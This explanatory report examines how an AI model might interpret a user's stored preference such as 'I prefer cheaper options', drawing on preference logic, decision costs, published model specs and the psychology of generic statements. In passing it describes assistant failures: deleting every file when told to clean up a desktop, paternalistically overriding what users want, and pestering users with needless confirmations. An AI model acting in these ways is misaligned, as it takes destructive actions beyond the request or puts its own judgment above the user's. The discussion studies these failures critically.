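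The other readings came from researchers interested in exceptions. Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, defines both the strong comparison and the comparison of best with best. The optimistic reading also draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on default rules. Kaci credits the pessimistic reading to Benferhat, Dubois and colleagues (2002), in *Bipolar possibilistic representations*. She also discusses a fifth, "opportunistic" reading, which requires only that some cheap flight be preferred to some expensive one. This reading is so weak that a person could prefer A to B and B to A at once.

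### The four flights

Suppose the traveller has said only that they prefer cheap flights to expensive ones. On the strong reading, both cheap flights rank above both expensive ones. On the ceteris paribus reading, the cheap direct flight ranks above the expensive direct one, and the cheap flight with a stop ranks above the expensive one with a stop, but the order of the cheap flight with a stop and the expensive direct flight is left open. The optimistic and pessimistic readings also allow more than one ranking, so an assistant needs a further rule to choose one.

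da Silva Neves and Kaci, in *A Psychological Study of Comparative Non-monotonic Preferences Semantics*, set out an algorithm for each. The optimistic algorithm assumes that an option is good unless some statement counts against it, and works from the top down:

1. Put into the top group every option that is not on the losing side of any statement.
2. Discard every statement that has an option from this group on its winning side, because the ranking now satisfies it.
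3. Repeat with the remaining options and statements to form the next group down.

The pessimistic algorithm treats an option as bad unless some statement favours it, and ranks options from the bottom up. It first puts every option that is not on the winning side of any statement into the bottom group. It then discards every statement that has an option from this group on its losing side, and repeats the process with the remaining options.

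Given only "cheap over expensive", both algorithms rank the two cheap flights above the two expensive ones, just as the strong reading does. An assistant using either algorithm would book a flight with a stop to save money, although the traveller has said nothing about stops. This ranking comes from the algorithms' assumptions about whatever she left out, and the readings themselves don't require it.

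Now she adds that she would take the expensive direct flight over the cheap one with a stop. This is the same as saying "I prefer direct flights to cheap ones" under von Wright's expansion.

The strong reading makes her two statements inconsistent. Her first statement implies that she prefers every cheap flight to every expensive one, so she must prefer a cheap flight with a stop to an expensive direct flight, but her second statement implies the opposite.

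On the ceteris paribus reading, the first statement still implies that she prefers cheap-direct to dear-direct and cheap-stop to dear-stop. The second mentions both features, so there is nothing left to hold equal, and it implies only that she prefers dear-direct to cheap-stop. Together, these three preferences rank the flights from best to worst as cheap-direct, dear-direct, cheap-stop, dear-stop. The ranking also implies a preference she never stated, for a direct flight over one with a stop at the same price.

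The optimistic algorithm first selects the options that are not on the losing side of any statement. Both dear flights are on the losing side of the first statement and cheap-stop is on the losing side of the second, so only cheap-direct enters the top group. The algorithm then discards "cheap over dear" because cheap-direct is on its winning side. Only cheap-stop is on the losing side of a remaining statement, so both dear flights enter the second group and cheap-stop comes last.

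The pessimistic algorithm starts by putting every option that is on no statement's winning side in the bottom group. Both cheap flights are on the winning side of the first statement and dear-direct is on the winning side of the second, so only dear-stop enters that group. Dear-stop is on the losing side of "cheap over dear", so the algorithm then discards that statement. Only dear-direct is on the winning side of the remaining statement, so the two cheap flights form the next group up and dear-direct comes first.

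| Reading | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Strong | None, because the statements contradict each other |
| Ceteris paribus | Cheap-direct, dear-direct, cheap-stop, dear-stop |
| Optimistic algorithm | Cheap-direct, then both dear flights, then cheap-stop |
| Pessimistic algorithm | Dear-direct, then both cheap flights, then dear-stop |

Only the ceteris paribus ranking looks right. The optimistic algorithm ranks dear-stop above cheap-stop, so if both direct flights sold out, the assistant would pay extra for the same stop. The pessimistic algorithm is worse because it ranks dear-direct above cheap-direct. Although the customer asked for cheaper options, the assistant would book the expensive direct flight even when the cheap one was still available.

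Both mistakes have the same cause. Each algorithm discards "cheap over expensive" as soon as the ranking satisfies it in the weak sense the reading requires, and then ignores price when it sorts the remaining flights. The optimistic algorithm would give the sensible ranking if the traveller also said "cheap-stop over expensive-stop", and the pessimistic algorithm would do so if she also said "cheap-direct over expensive-direct". Nobody would think to add these statements, and on the ceteris paribus reading "cheap over expensive" already implies both.

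This reading suits the example with prices, but it may not be best for every preference. In an experiment with restaurant menus, da Silva Neves and Kaci found that the optimistic and pessimistic readings fitted people's rankings better. This is probably because the best wine depends on the dish, whereas a lower price is welcome on almost any flight.

But the strong reading fails even on ordinary pairs of preferences. In *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, Doyle and Wellman (1994) consider someone who thinks high-paying jobs are at least as good as low-paying ones, and jobs with short hours at least as good as jobs with long hours. If each claim covers every pair of jobs, a high-paying job with long hours must be at least as good as a low-paying job with short hours, and vice versa. The two jobs must then be equally good, so she can't prefer either one. If both preferences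 are strict, they contradict each other. An assistant that read every remembered preference in the strong sense would have this problem with almost any user who had stated two.

### Holding other things equal

To use the ceteris paribus reading, we have to say which other things must be equal. Two flights are never alike in every respect, since they at least have different flight numbers. Doyle and Wellman sort options into classes whose members count as the same for the purpose at hand, and compare options only within a class. The classes can change with the context, since a ten-minute difference in arrival time may not matter for a holiday but could matter a great deal for a funeral.

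Under this reading, an assistant can also miss obvious choices. Suppose a traveller prefers cheap flights to expensive ones and direct flights to those with a stop, and the only flights on sale are a cheap direct one and an expensive one with a stop. These differ in both price and stops, so the assistant can't rank them using either preference alone. But it can imagine an expensive direct flight, which is worse than the cheap direct flight and better than the expensive one with a stop. The cheap direct flight is therefore the better choice. Doyle and Wellman note that such chains of comparisons sometimes have to include fictitious options.

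Suppose a traveller has said only that she prefers cheap flights to expensive ones and direct flights to flights with a stop. The assistant then doesn't know whether she wants a cheap flight with a stop or an expensive direct one, and comparing both with an imagined third flight won't settle it. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) point out in *CP-nets* that ceteris paribus ("all else being equal") statements don't specify trade-offs.

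Language models are poor at drawing that conclusion. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. When the ranking did not settle the question, all four models nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even if that bundle had one item and the other had twenty. They seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption. An assistant that treated features the same way would put one feature first and use the others only to break ties, so if it put price first, it would accept a stop to save a dollar.

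CP-nets (conditional preference networks) are Boutilier and colleagues' method for storing ceteris paribus preferences. Ten features with two values each make 1,024 options, far too many for a user to rank. A CP-net instead has a small table for each feature, which gives the user's favourite value and any other features it depends on. In their example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with the fish soup but red with the vegetable soup. Soup is a "parent" of wine because the choice of wine depends on it.

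Finding the best available option is easy. The program fixes the features that are already determined, then goes through the others, parents first, and gives each the preferred value. If the kitchen has run out of fish soup, the program chooses vegetable soup and then red wine. Comparing two particular dinners can be much harder, and Boutilier and colleagues show that there is probably no fast general method for large networks.

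The structure of a CP-net can also settle a trade-off that the user never discussed. Suppose a traveller prefers direct flights, and wants a window seat on a direct flight but an aisle seat on one with a stop. If she can only get an aisle seat, the CP-net ranks the direct flight above the one with a stop, even though she would have the seat she wants only on the flight with a stop. The seat is the same on both, so her preference for direct flights determines the ranking. In general, a preference about a parent feature outranks a preference about the features that depend on it. She only meant to explain which seat she likes, but the CP-net also treats her seat as less important than whether the flight is direct.

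An extension called TCP-nets lets users state directly which features matter more to them. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, a traveller says that if she flies at night, a better seat matters more to her than a better airline. "I prefer an expensive direct flight to a cheap one with a stop" is the same kind of statement, without the condition. It adds the relative importance of price and stops, which "I prefer cheap flights to expensive ones" left out, but not how much more she would pay to avoid a stop.

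### Why anyone would say it

If "I prefer cheaper options" means only that the user prefers the cheaper option when all else is equal, the assistant learns nothing new from it. Almost everyone has that preference, even people who distrust cheap hotels, since they usually expect those hotels to be worse in some other respect.

People don't usually state what their listener already assumes. So when a user tells an assistant that she prefers cheaper options, she probably means that price matters more to her than to most people, and that she would give up more comfort or convenience to save money. Her sentence doesn't entail this, so the assistant has to infer it from why she would have said it, just as the listener in Tessler and Goodman's model learns from a speaker's decision to use a generic at all.

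We still can't tell from her statement how heavily she weighs price. As an invented example of how much uncertainty remains, suppose that a third of travellers would pay up to $50 to avoid a stop, a third up to $150 and a third up to $250, and that the direct flight costs between $0 and $300 more, with every amount equally likely. The three groups would then take the flight with a stop in five sixths, a half and a sixth of cases. On Tessler and Goodman's model, a listener who hears her statement weights each group's probability by that share. The chance that she is in the thriftiest group rises from 33% to 56%, and the chance that she is in the least thrifty falls from 33% to 11%. The most she would pay to avoid a stop drops, on average, from $150 to about $106.

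If a stop would save her $200, the assistant should probably book it, since there is an 89% chance that it would suit her. If it would save $40, the assistant should book the direct flight, which all three groups would choose. At $100, booking the stop is right only 56% of the time, and asking her a quick question would help more than analyzing her sentence further.

The argument works only for features that nearly everyone values in the same direction, such as price, speed and reliability. "I prefer window seats" is informative even if it means only that the user would choose the window over an otherwise identical aisle seat, because many people would choose the aisle. An assistant therefore has much less reason to conclude that a window seat is especially important to her. It would be a mistake to book her a flight with a stop in Frankfurt just to get a window seat.

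How the user came to state the preference also matters. If a settings page asked her to list her preferences, she may have written "cheaper options" just to fill the box. If she volunteered it after the assistant suggested three expensive hotels, she probably meant mainly that those hotels cost too much.

Users may have good reason to make that correction. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) measured how much language models would in effect pay for desirable features when they knew nothing about the user. The amounts were about twice human estimates for Gemini 3.1 Pro, three times for GPT-4o and four times for Llama 70B. A person with ordinary views about money might tell such an assistant that she prefers cheaper options. The assistant should then give price more weight than before, which may only bring it in line with the average traveller.

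### How a logic makes room for exceptions

Suppose a traveller says that she prefers window seats, and later adds that she prefers the aisle on overnight flights. On the ceteris paribus reading, these statements contradict each other, though nobody would normally take them that way. For two overnight seats that differ only in position, the first statement favours the window and the second favours the aisle. The strong reading has the same problem. Kaci, using an example about fish, meat and red wine, concludes that these two readings are the most natural but leave no room for exceptions.

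The optimistic reading does allow exceptions. It takes her general statement to require only that she prefer some window seat to every aisle seat, and a window seat on a daytime flight can meet that requirement even if she prefers the aisle at night. Researchers developed the reading to allow such exceptions, but this also caused the mistake with the four flights, because a single case that satisfies the rule can permit exceptions where the rule should have applied.

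The usual remedy is to keep the ceteris paribus reading and add the specificity principle, under which a statement about a narrower case overrides a conflicting statement about a broader one. In Sek-Wah Tan and Judea Pearl's method, as Kaci describes it, a program applies the most specific preferences first, then adds more general ones wherever they cause no contradiction. The traveller gets an aisle seat at night and a window seat by day. *Qualitative Decision Theory* (Tan and Pearl, 1994) also lets users attach a degree to each desire, so that a program can record its strength as well as when it applies. Van Benthem and colleagues instead take the general statement to cover only normal circumstances, here daytime flights. Either way, as Kaci notes, the program needs extra information about which statement is more specific or which circumstances are normal.

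Exceptions can have exceptions. Boutilier describes a user who prefers coffee but would rather have tea if the coffee urn is empty and coffee would take a while. Late at night, she wants coffee despite the wait. He makes these statements consistent by treating a conditional preference as a claim about the best situations in which its condition holds. "I prefer coffee" is true if she has coffee in the best situations overall. "If the urn is empty, I prefer tea" is true if she has tea in the best situations where the urn is empty. No situation with an empty urn is among the best overall, so both statements can be true.

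The specificity principle can choose between statements only when one covers a narrower case than the other. Suppose a user says she wants direct flights for work, but in December she wants the cheapest flight because she is saving for presents. She then has to fly to a client on December 10. Both statements apply, but neither is more specific, because she may also travel for work in other months and for other reasons in December. The principle doesn't help with the funeral either, because there the user has stated only one preference.

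### Outweighed preferences and preferences that lose their basis

Logicians have a more general way to represent rules with exceptions. Raymond Reiter's default logic (1980) formalizes the default reasoning that Carlson described. When two defaults conflict, it allows two different sets of conclusions and does not choose between them. Pearl's System Z (1990) works out an order of priority from the rules themselves. It treats a rule as general, and gives it the lowest priority, if a program can follow it without breaking any of the others. Exceptions to that rule get a higher priority. The optimistic algorithm applies the same procedure to preferences.

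A priority order works well when one consideration outweighs another, but a new fact can also remove the reason for a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Jérôme Lang and Leendert van der Torre, in which someone wants to eat the sushi on a plate and then learns that it contains old fish. She wanted the sushi because she assumed it was fresh, so she loses her reason to eat it rather than weighing that reason against her health. The philosopher John Horty, whose 2012 book uses default logic to describe reasons for action, allows for a reason to be either overridden by another reason or removed from consideration by a fact.

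The difference matters because an outweighed preference still counts in the rest of the decision. Arriving on time for the funeral outweighs price. If three flights arrive on time, the assistant should still pick the cheapest, other things being equal. But if the traveller's employer is paying for a trip, and she asked for cheaper options only to protect her savings, her reason no longer applies. The assistant shouldn't use price even to break a tie on her behalf, although her employer may well care about the price.

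To tell these cases apart, the assistant again needs to know her reason. Von Wright distinguished extrinsic preferences, which rest on a reason, from intrinsic ones, which don't. His example is a person who prefers claret to hock, a white wine, because claret is better for her health. If her doctor told her claret was no healthier, that preference would lose its basis, whereas someone who simply likes the taste would go on drinking claret.

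Lang and van der Torre also propose that a preference should still hold after its holder learns something they already expected. This suggests testing a possible exception by asking whether the user expected such cases when stating the preference. A consultant who flies to see clients every week presumably had those flights in mind when she said she prefers cheaper options, so a work trip gives the assistant little reason to set her preference aside. She is much less likely to have been thinking of funerals, so a trip to a funeral gives the assistant more reason to make an exception.

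### The alternatives she had in mind

The philosopher Kyle Blumberg has argued that claims about what someone prefers depend on the relevant alternatives. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's steakhouse example, a diner prefers fish to meat and meat to vegetarian food. At a restaurant that serves only steak and salad, she prefers the steak. A companion who remembered only "she chose the steak" might order steak for her the next week at a seafood restaurant, even though she prefers fish.

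Hansson built this dependence into his account of ceteris paribus preference. He compares alternatives that are complete enough for the decision at hand, whereas other logicians compare entire possible worlds. When he and his wife were buying a table, the relevant alternatives were tables for their living room, so his remark about round tables did not apply to tables for a conference hall.

Doyle and Wellman prove that if A is at least as good as B across a wide set of options, it is also at least as good in any smaller set taken from it. The reverse does not hold, because A can be better than B throughout a small set and worse elsewhere. Most remembered preferences were formed over a small set of options. If a user writes "I prefer cheaper options" while looking at eight hotels near a railway station, all with private bathrooms, her statement is good evidence about hotels of that kind but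 much weaker evidence about a dormitory bed ten miles out of town.

The word "cheaper" is also ambiguous because it depends on a comparison. She did not ask for the cheapest hotel, and on a list of eight, three or four might count as cheaper. If the hotels cost between $90 and $240, she may have meant the ones around $100. In a city where rooms start at $30, an assistant that had stored only her sentence could send her to a hotel much worse than any she had been considering. Storing a short note with the preference, such as "said while comparing station hotels at $90 to $240", would preserve most of the context the assistant needs.

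## When the situation should win over a stated preference

An assistant booking the funeral flight can follow the user's preference and buy the cheapest ticket, set the preference aside and buy one that arrives on time, or ask her what she wants. The right choice depends both on what she meant by "I prefer cheaper options" and on how bad each mistake would be, so an assistant that is fairly sure a preference applies may still do better not to act on it.

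### Apply, set aside or ask

The following comparison is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. Let q be the probability that the user would want the assistant to follow the preference in the present choice. She loses c₁ if the assistant wrongly follows the preference, c₂ if it wrongly sets the preference aside, and k in time and attention if she answers a question.

Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that the preference applies. Wrongly applying it would do 10 units of harm, wrongly setting it aside would do 2, and asking the user would do 0.5.

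| Action | Expected loss | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | (1 − q) × c₁ | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| Set aside | q × c₂ | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |
| Ask | k | 0.5 |

Asking the user whether the preference applies is best. If the assistant can't ask, it should set the preference aside, even though the preference probably applies, because wrongly applying it would be five times as bad as wrongly setting it aside. Applying it would be better only if the assistant were more than five-sixths sure that it applies. In general, applying a preference is better only when q is greater than c₁/(c₁ + c₂), where q is the probability that the preference applies, c₁ is the harm from wrongly applying it, and c₂ is the harm from wrongly setting it aside.

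With these values, asking is best when q is between 25% and 95%. That range narrows as questions become more burdensome, and it disappears once k reaches c₁c₂/(c₁ + c₂), which is about 1.67 here. This threshold is always lower than both c₁ and c₂, so if either mistake would be less trouble for the user than answering a question, the assistant shouldn't ask, however unsure it is. For example, it shouldn't ask whether to buy a $4 cable or a $5 one.

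Prevalence is only a starting point for estimating q, because q describes one flight on one day. Even if the user usually accepts worse flights to save money, q can be close to zero for the flight to the funeral.

The comparison leaves out three complications. An assistant can often follow a preference in part, for instance by picking the cheapest flight that arrives on time. The user's answer may not settle the matter, since a tired person may tap "yes" without reading. An answer can also apply to later decisions. If the user explains that price doesn't matter on work trips, that may settle the next twenty bookings, so a question can be worth asking even when the present booking alone wouldn't justify it.

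But Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Bother Me Again?* that an assistant can complete every task correctly and still wear its user out with repeated questions and needless confirmations. They built a simulated environment to test whether assistants learn when to clarify, when to confirm and when to act. They also point out that preferences depend on context. A user may be happy for an assistant to act alone on work tasks but want to approve any message to her family, and she may become stricter after a bad experience, such as a message sent too early. In the benchmark, 18 of the 56 pairings of a user with a kind of preference have different settings for work and personal life. The four users are based on characters from two television comedies, so this is weak evidence of how common such differences are among real people. It does suggest that no single value of k will suit every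 user, or even one user in every context.

### What should change the estimate

A stated preference is easiest to override when the user gives a newer or narrower instruction. If she writes "get me there by ten, whatever it costs", she has herself set aside any general preference for low prices. The same conclusion follows from the specificity principle.

A later request doesn't always cancel an earlier one. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports one of its examples in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts both placing the order right away and flatly refusing as violations, because the first ignores the earlier request and the second takes it too far.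 The model should ask whether the user intended this as an exception or would rather wait a little before deciding. The user made the earlier request for moments like this, so the later request's being more recent is little evidence that it should override the earlier one.

An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and treat one exception as a change to the general preference. The German site KIberblick reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) that the Spec tells models not to treat a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. So after the funeral, the assistant should go back to looking for low fares.

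The reason behind a preference can make an exception much more or much less likely. Someone who asks for short answers because she reads them on her phone at work probably wants a longer one when she sits down in the evening to understand her mortgage. If she asks for short answers because reading gives her migraines, she still needs a short answer about the mortgage.

It also matters who benefits from a choice and who has to live with it. A user choosing a wheelchair for her father saves money by buying a cheap one, but he has to sit in it. The assistant learned from her remark about price how she trades her own comfort for her own money, but the remark is weak evidence of how she would trade his comfort. c₁ and c₂ should therefore include what happens to him. The Spec has a related rule about side effects. As 日本時事新聞 describes it, a model needs explicit and specific permission before it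 imposes a burden on the user well beyond what the request naturally implies, or affects other people in ways that go beyond ordinary social norms.

Safety and reversibility mostly affect how bad a mistake would be. If a hotel offers free cancellation, booking the wrong room takes the user a minute to fix, so the assistant can simply apply her preference. Booking the wrong non-refundable room is worse, and buying a cheap ladder that collapses is much worse still. KIberblick describes an example from the Spec in which an agent pays a user's bills automatically but checks with the user first if the payee's bank details have changed. The user's standing instruction is still valid, but fraud is now more likely, and money sent to a thief may be impossible to get back.

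Limited resources can strengthen a preference as well as weaken it. Suppose a user likes direct flights but has $400 left for a whole trip. An assistant that considered only the flight would choose a direct one for $350, leaving her $50 for a room and everything else. If she prefers cheap options, the same small budget makes following her preference more important. Similarly, a person who enjoys detailed explanations may need a short one if she has four minutes before a meeting.

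When the assistant writes something for the user to share, the audience is someone else. A user who says "I hate long answers" is describing what she likes to read, which is little help in deciding how long a eulogy she will deliver should be. She may like jokes in her chats but presumably doesn't want them in a letter to the tax office. The problem is more serious with personal facts. KIberblick recounts the Spec's example of a woman who tells the model she is pregnant and later asks it to write a message to her colleagues. The model must not reveal the pregnancy in the message, but it may still use the fact when it answers her privately.

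### The flight, the car seat and the cable

These factors lead to different answers for the three purchases. The figures below are also invented, but they are in dollars, so c₁ is roughly what the user would pay to keep the assistant from wrongly applying the preference.

| Purchase | q | c₁ | c₂ | k | Apply | Set aside | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer cable | 0.97 | 8 | 10 | 1 | **0.24** | 9.70 | 1 |
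| Child's car seat | 0.18 | 100 | 80 | 2 | 82 | 14.40 | **2** |
| Funeral flight | 0.01 | 2,000 | 150 | 5 | 1,980 | **1.50** | 5 |

The assistant should just buy the cheaper cable. Either mistake is small, and the preference almost certainly applies.

For the car seat, q comes from the earlier estimate of how often a parent who prefers cheaper options would take a cheaper, lower-rated seat. The assistant has good reason to think this parent wants the better seat, but buying it without asking would spend $80 of her money on a guess, and she can answer in a few seconds. Asking only "Do you want the cheaper seat?" would leave her to find out what she would be giving up. It would be more useful to tell her that both seats meet the legal crash standard, if they do, and that the cheaper one was rated lower because parents found it hard to install, which she may not mind.

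The funeral flight is the one case where the assistant should set the preference aside without asking. She almost certainly wants to arrive before the service, and k is higher because she already has enough to deal with. But the conclusion depends on the fare. If the flight that arrives on time costs $1,500 more instead of $150 more, wrongly setting the preference aside has an expected loss of $15, and asking is better again. She may not have the money, or she may prefer to follow the service by video, and the assistant shouldn't make that decision for her.

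### Following the words too closely

People state preferences without thinking of every case, so an assistant that always applied a stored preference would follow the words even in the cases where they fit worst. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives an example of misreading a request, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

The current version of the Model Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, argues more generally that a model that follows instructions only literally fails where people need it most, in the cases they "did not fully anticipate". The funeral is such a case. OpenAI expects the problem to grow as models do more on their own. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, its announcement of the new version, says that models need to understand people's intentions and values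 to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation.

A preference statement gives an assistant more guidance in such cases than an order does. *How to Talk so AI Will Learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) explains why by separating instructions, which tell an agent what to do, from descriptions, which tell it what is valuable. In the paper's task, a speaker helps a listener choose among mushrooms whose value depends on colour and texture. The instruction "Take the spotted green one" works perfectly if that mushroom is there, but is of little use once the listener has walked on to another patch. The description "Green ones are good" may leave the present choice open, but it still helps in patches the speaker has never seen. The paper's analysis shows that instructions work better when the listener has little autonomy, and descriptions work better when it must act independently.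 An experiment with human speakers supported the paper's model of how people choose what to say.

"I prefer cheaper options" is mostly a description. It means that a low price is good, and the assistant must weigh that against other concerns, such as how bad it would be to arrive late for a funeral. The instruction "book the cheapest option" leaves nothing to weigh. An assistant that saves the preference as an instruction therefore loses the reason to consider anything besides price, even though the two sentences look alike in a list of memories.

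Sumers and colleagues describe a listener that infers what a speaker values by considering why she chose her words. In their mushroom example, a green mushroom is worth the same wherever it grows, but a user making purchases may care about price more for one purpose than another. That difference is a good reason for the assistant to weigh other considerations alongside her stated preference, but the statement is also a standing request, so the assistant can't simply ignore it.

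### Guessing too freely

An assistant that is allowed to infer exceptions may infer too many. In the same passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Such a model replaces the user's judgment with its own, which OpenAI says risks paternalism or worse. Its example is a person about to send an angry email. The model can point out that they might regret it on reflection, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Mowshowitz says more bluntly that the model should warn people that they are being foolish, and then let them be.

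OpenAI has also given a reason that concerns its own power. It wants models to follow a chain of command, in which instructions from OpenAI, developers and users carry different levels of authority. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The argument also applies to some extent to a preference about hotel prices, even though that is hardly a moral question, because a slight bias towards comfort in an assistant with a billion users will move a great deal of money.

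There is reason to expect an assistant to be biased toward spending more, since the models tested in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* valued desirable features more highly than people do. Such a model will make exceptions to "cheaper" more readily than to "comfortable". If the company behind the assistant also earns a commission on bookings, each exception to "cheaper" brings in revenue, and the user has even less reason to trust the assistant's judgment about when she would want to spend more.

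A separate objection is that exceptions make the assistant unpredictable, even when each one is wise. A user who has asked for cheap options wants to stop checking prices. If the assistant sometimes departs from the preference without telling her, she has to start checking again, and when she finds an expensive booking she can't tell whether the assistant made an exception, lost the preference or misread it. When Anthropic introduced its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should think and behave, it granted that specific rules can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable. Anthropic uses such rules for a few high-stakes matters but otherwise relies on judgment, because rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw or when a model follows them too rigidly.

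These worries are serious, but always applying the preference doesn't avoid them. The user never said "even for funerals", so an assistant that books the late flight is also guessing what she wants, and guessing badly. Since it has to interpret her words either way, whether an exception is paternalistic depends on what the assistant bases it on.

In the funeral case, the user's own request justifies the exception. She asked for a flight to the service, and the cheapest flight would defeat that purpose. If the assistant also booked her a better hotel because it thought a woman in mourning deserved some comfort, it would be putting its own idea of what is good for her ahead of her preference. She has said nothing to suggest she wants a better hotel, and the cheap one would defeat no purpose of hers. A fair test is whether the assistant can point to something the user has said they want, or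 plainly wants from the present request, that following the preference would undermine. If it can't, it should follow the preference or ask.

The test is less decisive when both of the conflicting wishes are the user's own. In the lava cake example, the user wants the cake, but she also wanted somebody to stop her from ordering cakes on impulse. An assistant can cite her own words for either choice, so it should ask her.

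### Departing openly

An assistant can make an exception and say so, instead of making it silently or stopping to ask. For the funeral it might write: "The cheapest flight lands after the service starts, so I've chosen the cheapest one that arrives by noon. It costs $140 more." The user only has to respond if she objects.

This changes the earlier comparison, because if she notices a mistake, she only has the trouble of correcting it. In the first example, q was 0.8 and the two mistakes carried losses of 10 and 2. Suppose that reading a short notice adds a loss of 0.1, correcting a mistake adds 0.3, and she overlooks one notice in ten. Applying the preference openly then has an expected loss of about 0.35, and setting it aside openly about 0.48. Both are slightly better than asking, and applying the preference is now better than setting it aside, which reverses the earlier result. When mistakes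 are easy to fix, the assistant can do whatever the user most probably wants.

The advantage depends on her reading the notices. If she overlooks half of them, both losses rise above 1, and asking is clearly best. An assistant that explains every small choice will teach her to skim, so it should save its notices for departures she might object to. It should also put them where she will look, before the payment button rather than at the end of a long itinerary. For anything it can't undo, it has to tell her before it acts, which is close to asking.

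Telling the user when and why the assistant has departed from her preference answers most of the complaint about unpredictability, but only part of the complaint about paternalism. A default has some influence even when people are free to reject it, and a tired traveller may accept the better hotel because it is already in the basket. Still, people generally accept this kind of help from a good travel agent or a friend. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) includes the remark that we like people "looking out for us without being paternalistic", and an assistant is more likely to manage that if it shows its exceptions.

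### What developers have published

OpenAI's current rules come closest to covering this problem. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the October version added a subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. According to 日本時事新聞, models should carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations so that users don't have to repeat themselves, but should keep what a user said separate from what the model inferred. KIberblick quotes the rule that a model should not use context "merely because it is available". The model has to weigh the benefit against the chance that the information is out of date, misunderstood or wrong for the audience. If something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be expensive, the model should state its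 assumption or ask.

Under the Spec, a preference that a model has inferred from context may also never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level of authority. If ChatGPT has inferred from a user's old hotel searches that she likes to save money, and she now asks for a direct flight, it should look for a direct flight even if a connecting flight is cheaper. The rule is sound, but it doesn't cover the funeral case, where the user stated the preference herself and gave no instruction against it.

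As 日本時事新聞 explains, the principles in OpenAI's Spec have five levels of authority. A model may drop a "User" level principle only if the user clearly tells it to, but it may drop a "Guideline" level principle when the context makes it obvious that the principle doesn't fit. OpenAI says it wants as many of its instructions as possible at the Guideline level, to give users more freedom and avoid overprotecting them. The same distinction would suit users' stated preferences. An assistant could treat "I prefer cheaper options" as a guideline that it can set aside for a funeral, and "never book a layover" as a rule that only the user can lift. Users could choose how the assistant treats each preference, perhaps through a simple switch on the settings page.

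Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several, so offering only one is too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new arguments, so rewriting the content is too liberal. Claude should also ask when a request is truly ambiguous, and respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. These examples concern requests the user has just made. A preference stated three months ago is harder to interpret because Claude may no longer have the conversation that would show which readings are too literal or too liberal.

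When Google launched Personal Intelligence, it warned that Gemini might "over-personalize" by connecting unrelated topics, and that Gemini could struggle with timing and nuance, for example after a divorce. It told users to correct Gemini in the chat or give a bad response a thumbs-down. That helps with the next answer, but the user has to notice the mistake first. This is easy if Gemini brings up golf for no reason and much harder if it leaves the better flights off a list without telling the user.

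The companies' help pages mostly explain how to enter, edit and delete preferences, and give much less guidance on when an assistant should decline to use one. Neither the Spec nor the constitution specifies how sure a model should be before it makes an exception, or how it should weigh the inconvenience of a question against the harm of a mistake. Exact figures would be foolish in a document meant to cover everything from recipes to bank transfers. Worked examples could guide models instead, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new ones have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The lava cake example is better than most, but it would be more useful to have examples where nobody has said anything new and the only reason to set aside a user's stated preference is what she is trying to do that day.

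OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick points out. The Spec therefore describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and only tests can show how often they apply a preference they should have set aside.

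## How people generalize from generic and preference statements

To build an assistant that interprets "I prefer cheaper options" as a person would, developers need to know what people infer from such sentences. Psychologists have mostly studied these inferences using statements about invented animals, such as lorches and morseths, because people have no prior beliefs about them. Less of the evidence concerns individuals, and very little concerns preferences.

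### The gap between accepting and inferring

In 2010, psychologists Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman compared how much evidence people need to accept a generic with how much they infer from one. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. Some participants read a sentence such as "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches had them. Others learned that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of lorches had purple feathers, then said whether the generic was true.

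*Generalizing About Striking Properties* (Lazaridou-Chatzigoga, Katsos and Stockall, 2019) reports that people who read only a generic statement about a kind of animal estimated, on average, that 95.8% of the animals had the feature it described. But people accepted such statements when, on average, 69.1% of the animals had the feature, and some accepted them at 10% or 30%. If preference statements work the same way, a user who wants the cheaper option in 70% of her choices could sincerely say that she prefers cheaper options, and a listener would expect her to want it almost every time. An assistant that always chose the cheaper option for her would be wrong in 30% of her choices.

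Cella and colleagues repeated the experiment with 112 American adults, then extended it to statements about social groups. Their four preregistered studies had 665 participants. The gap was the same size for people as for animals, although the researchers had thought it might be smaller because members of a social group differ from one another more than skunks do. This makes the comparison with preferences a little more plausible, since one person's choices also vary a good deal.

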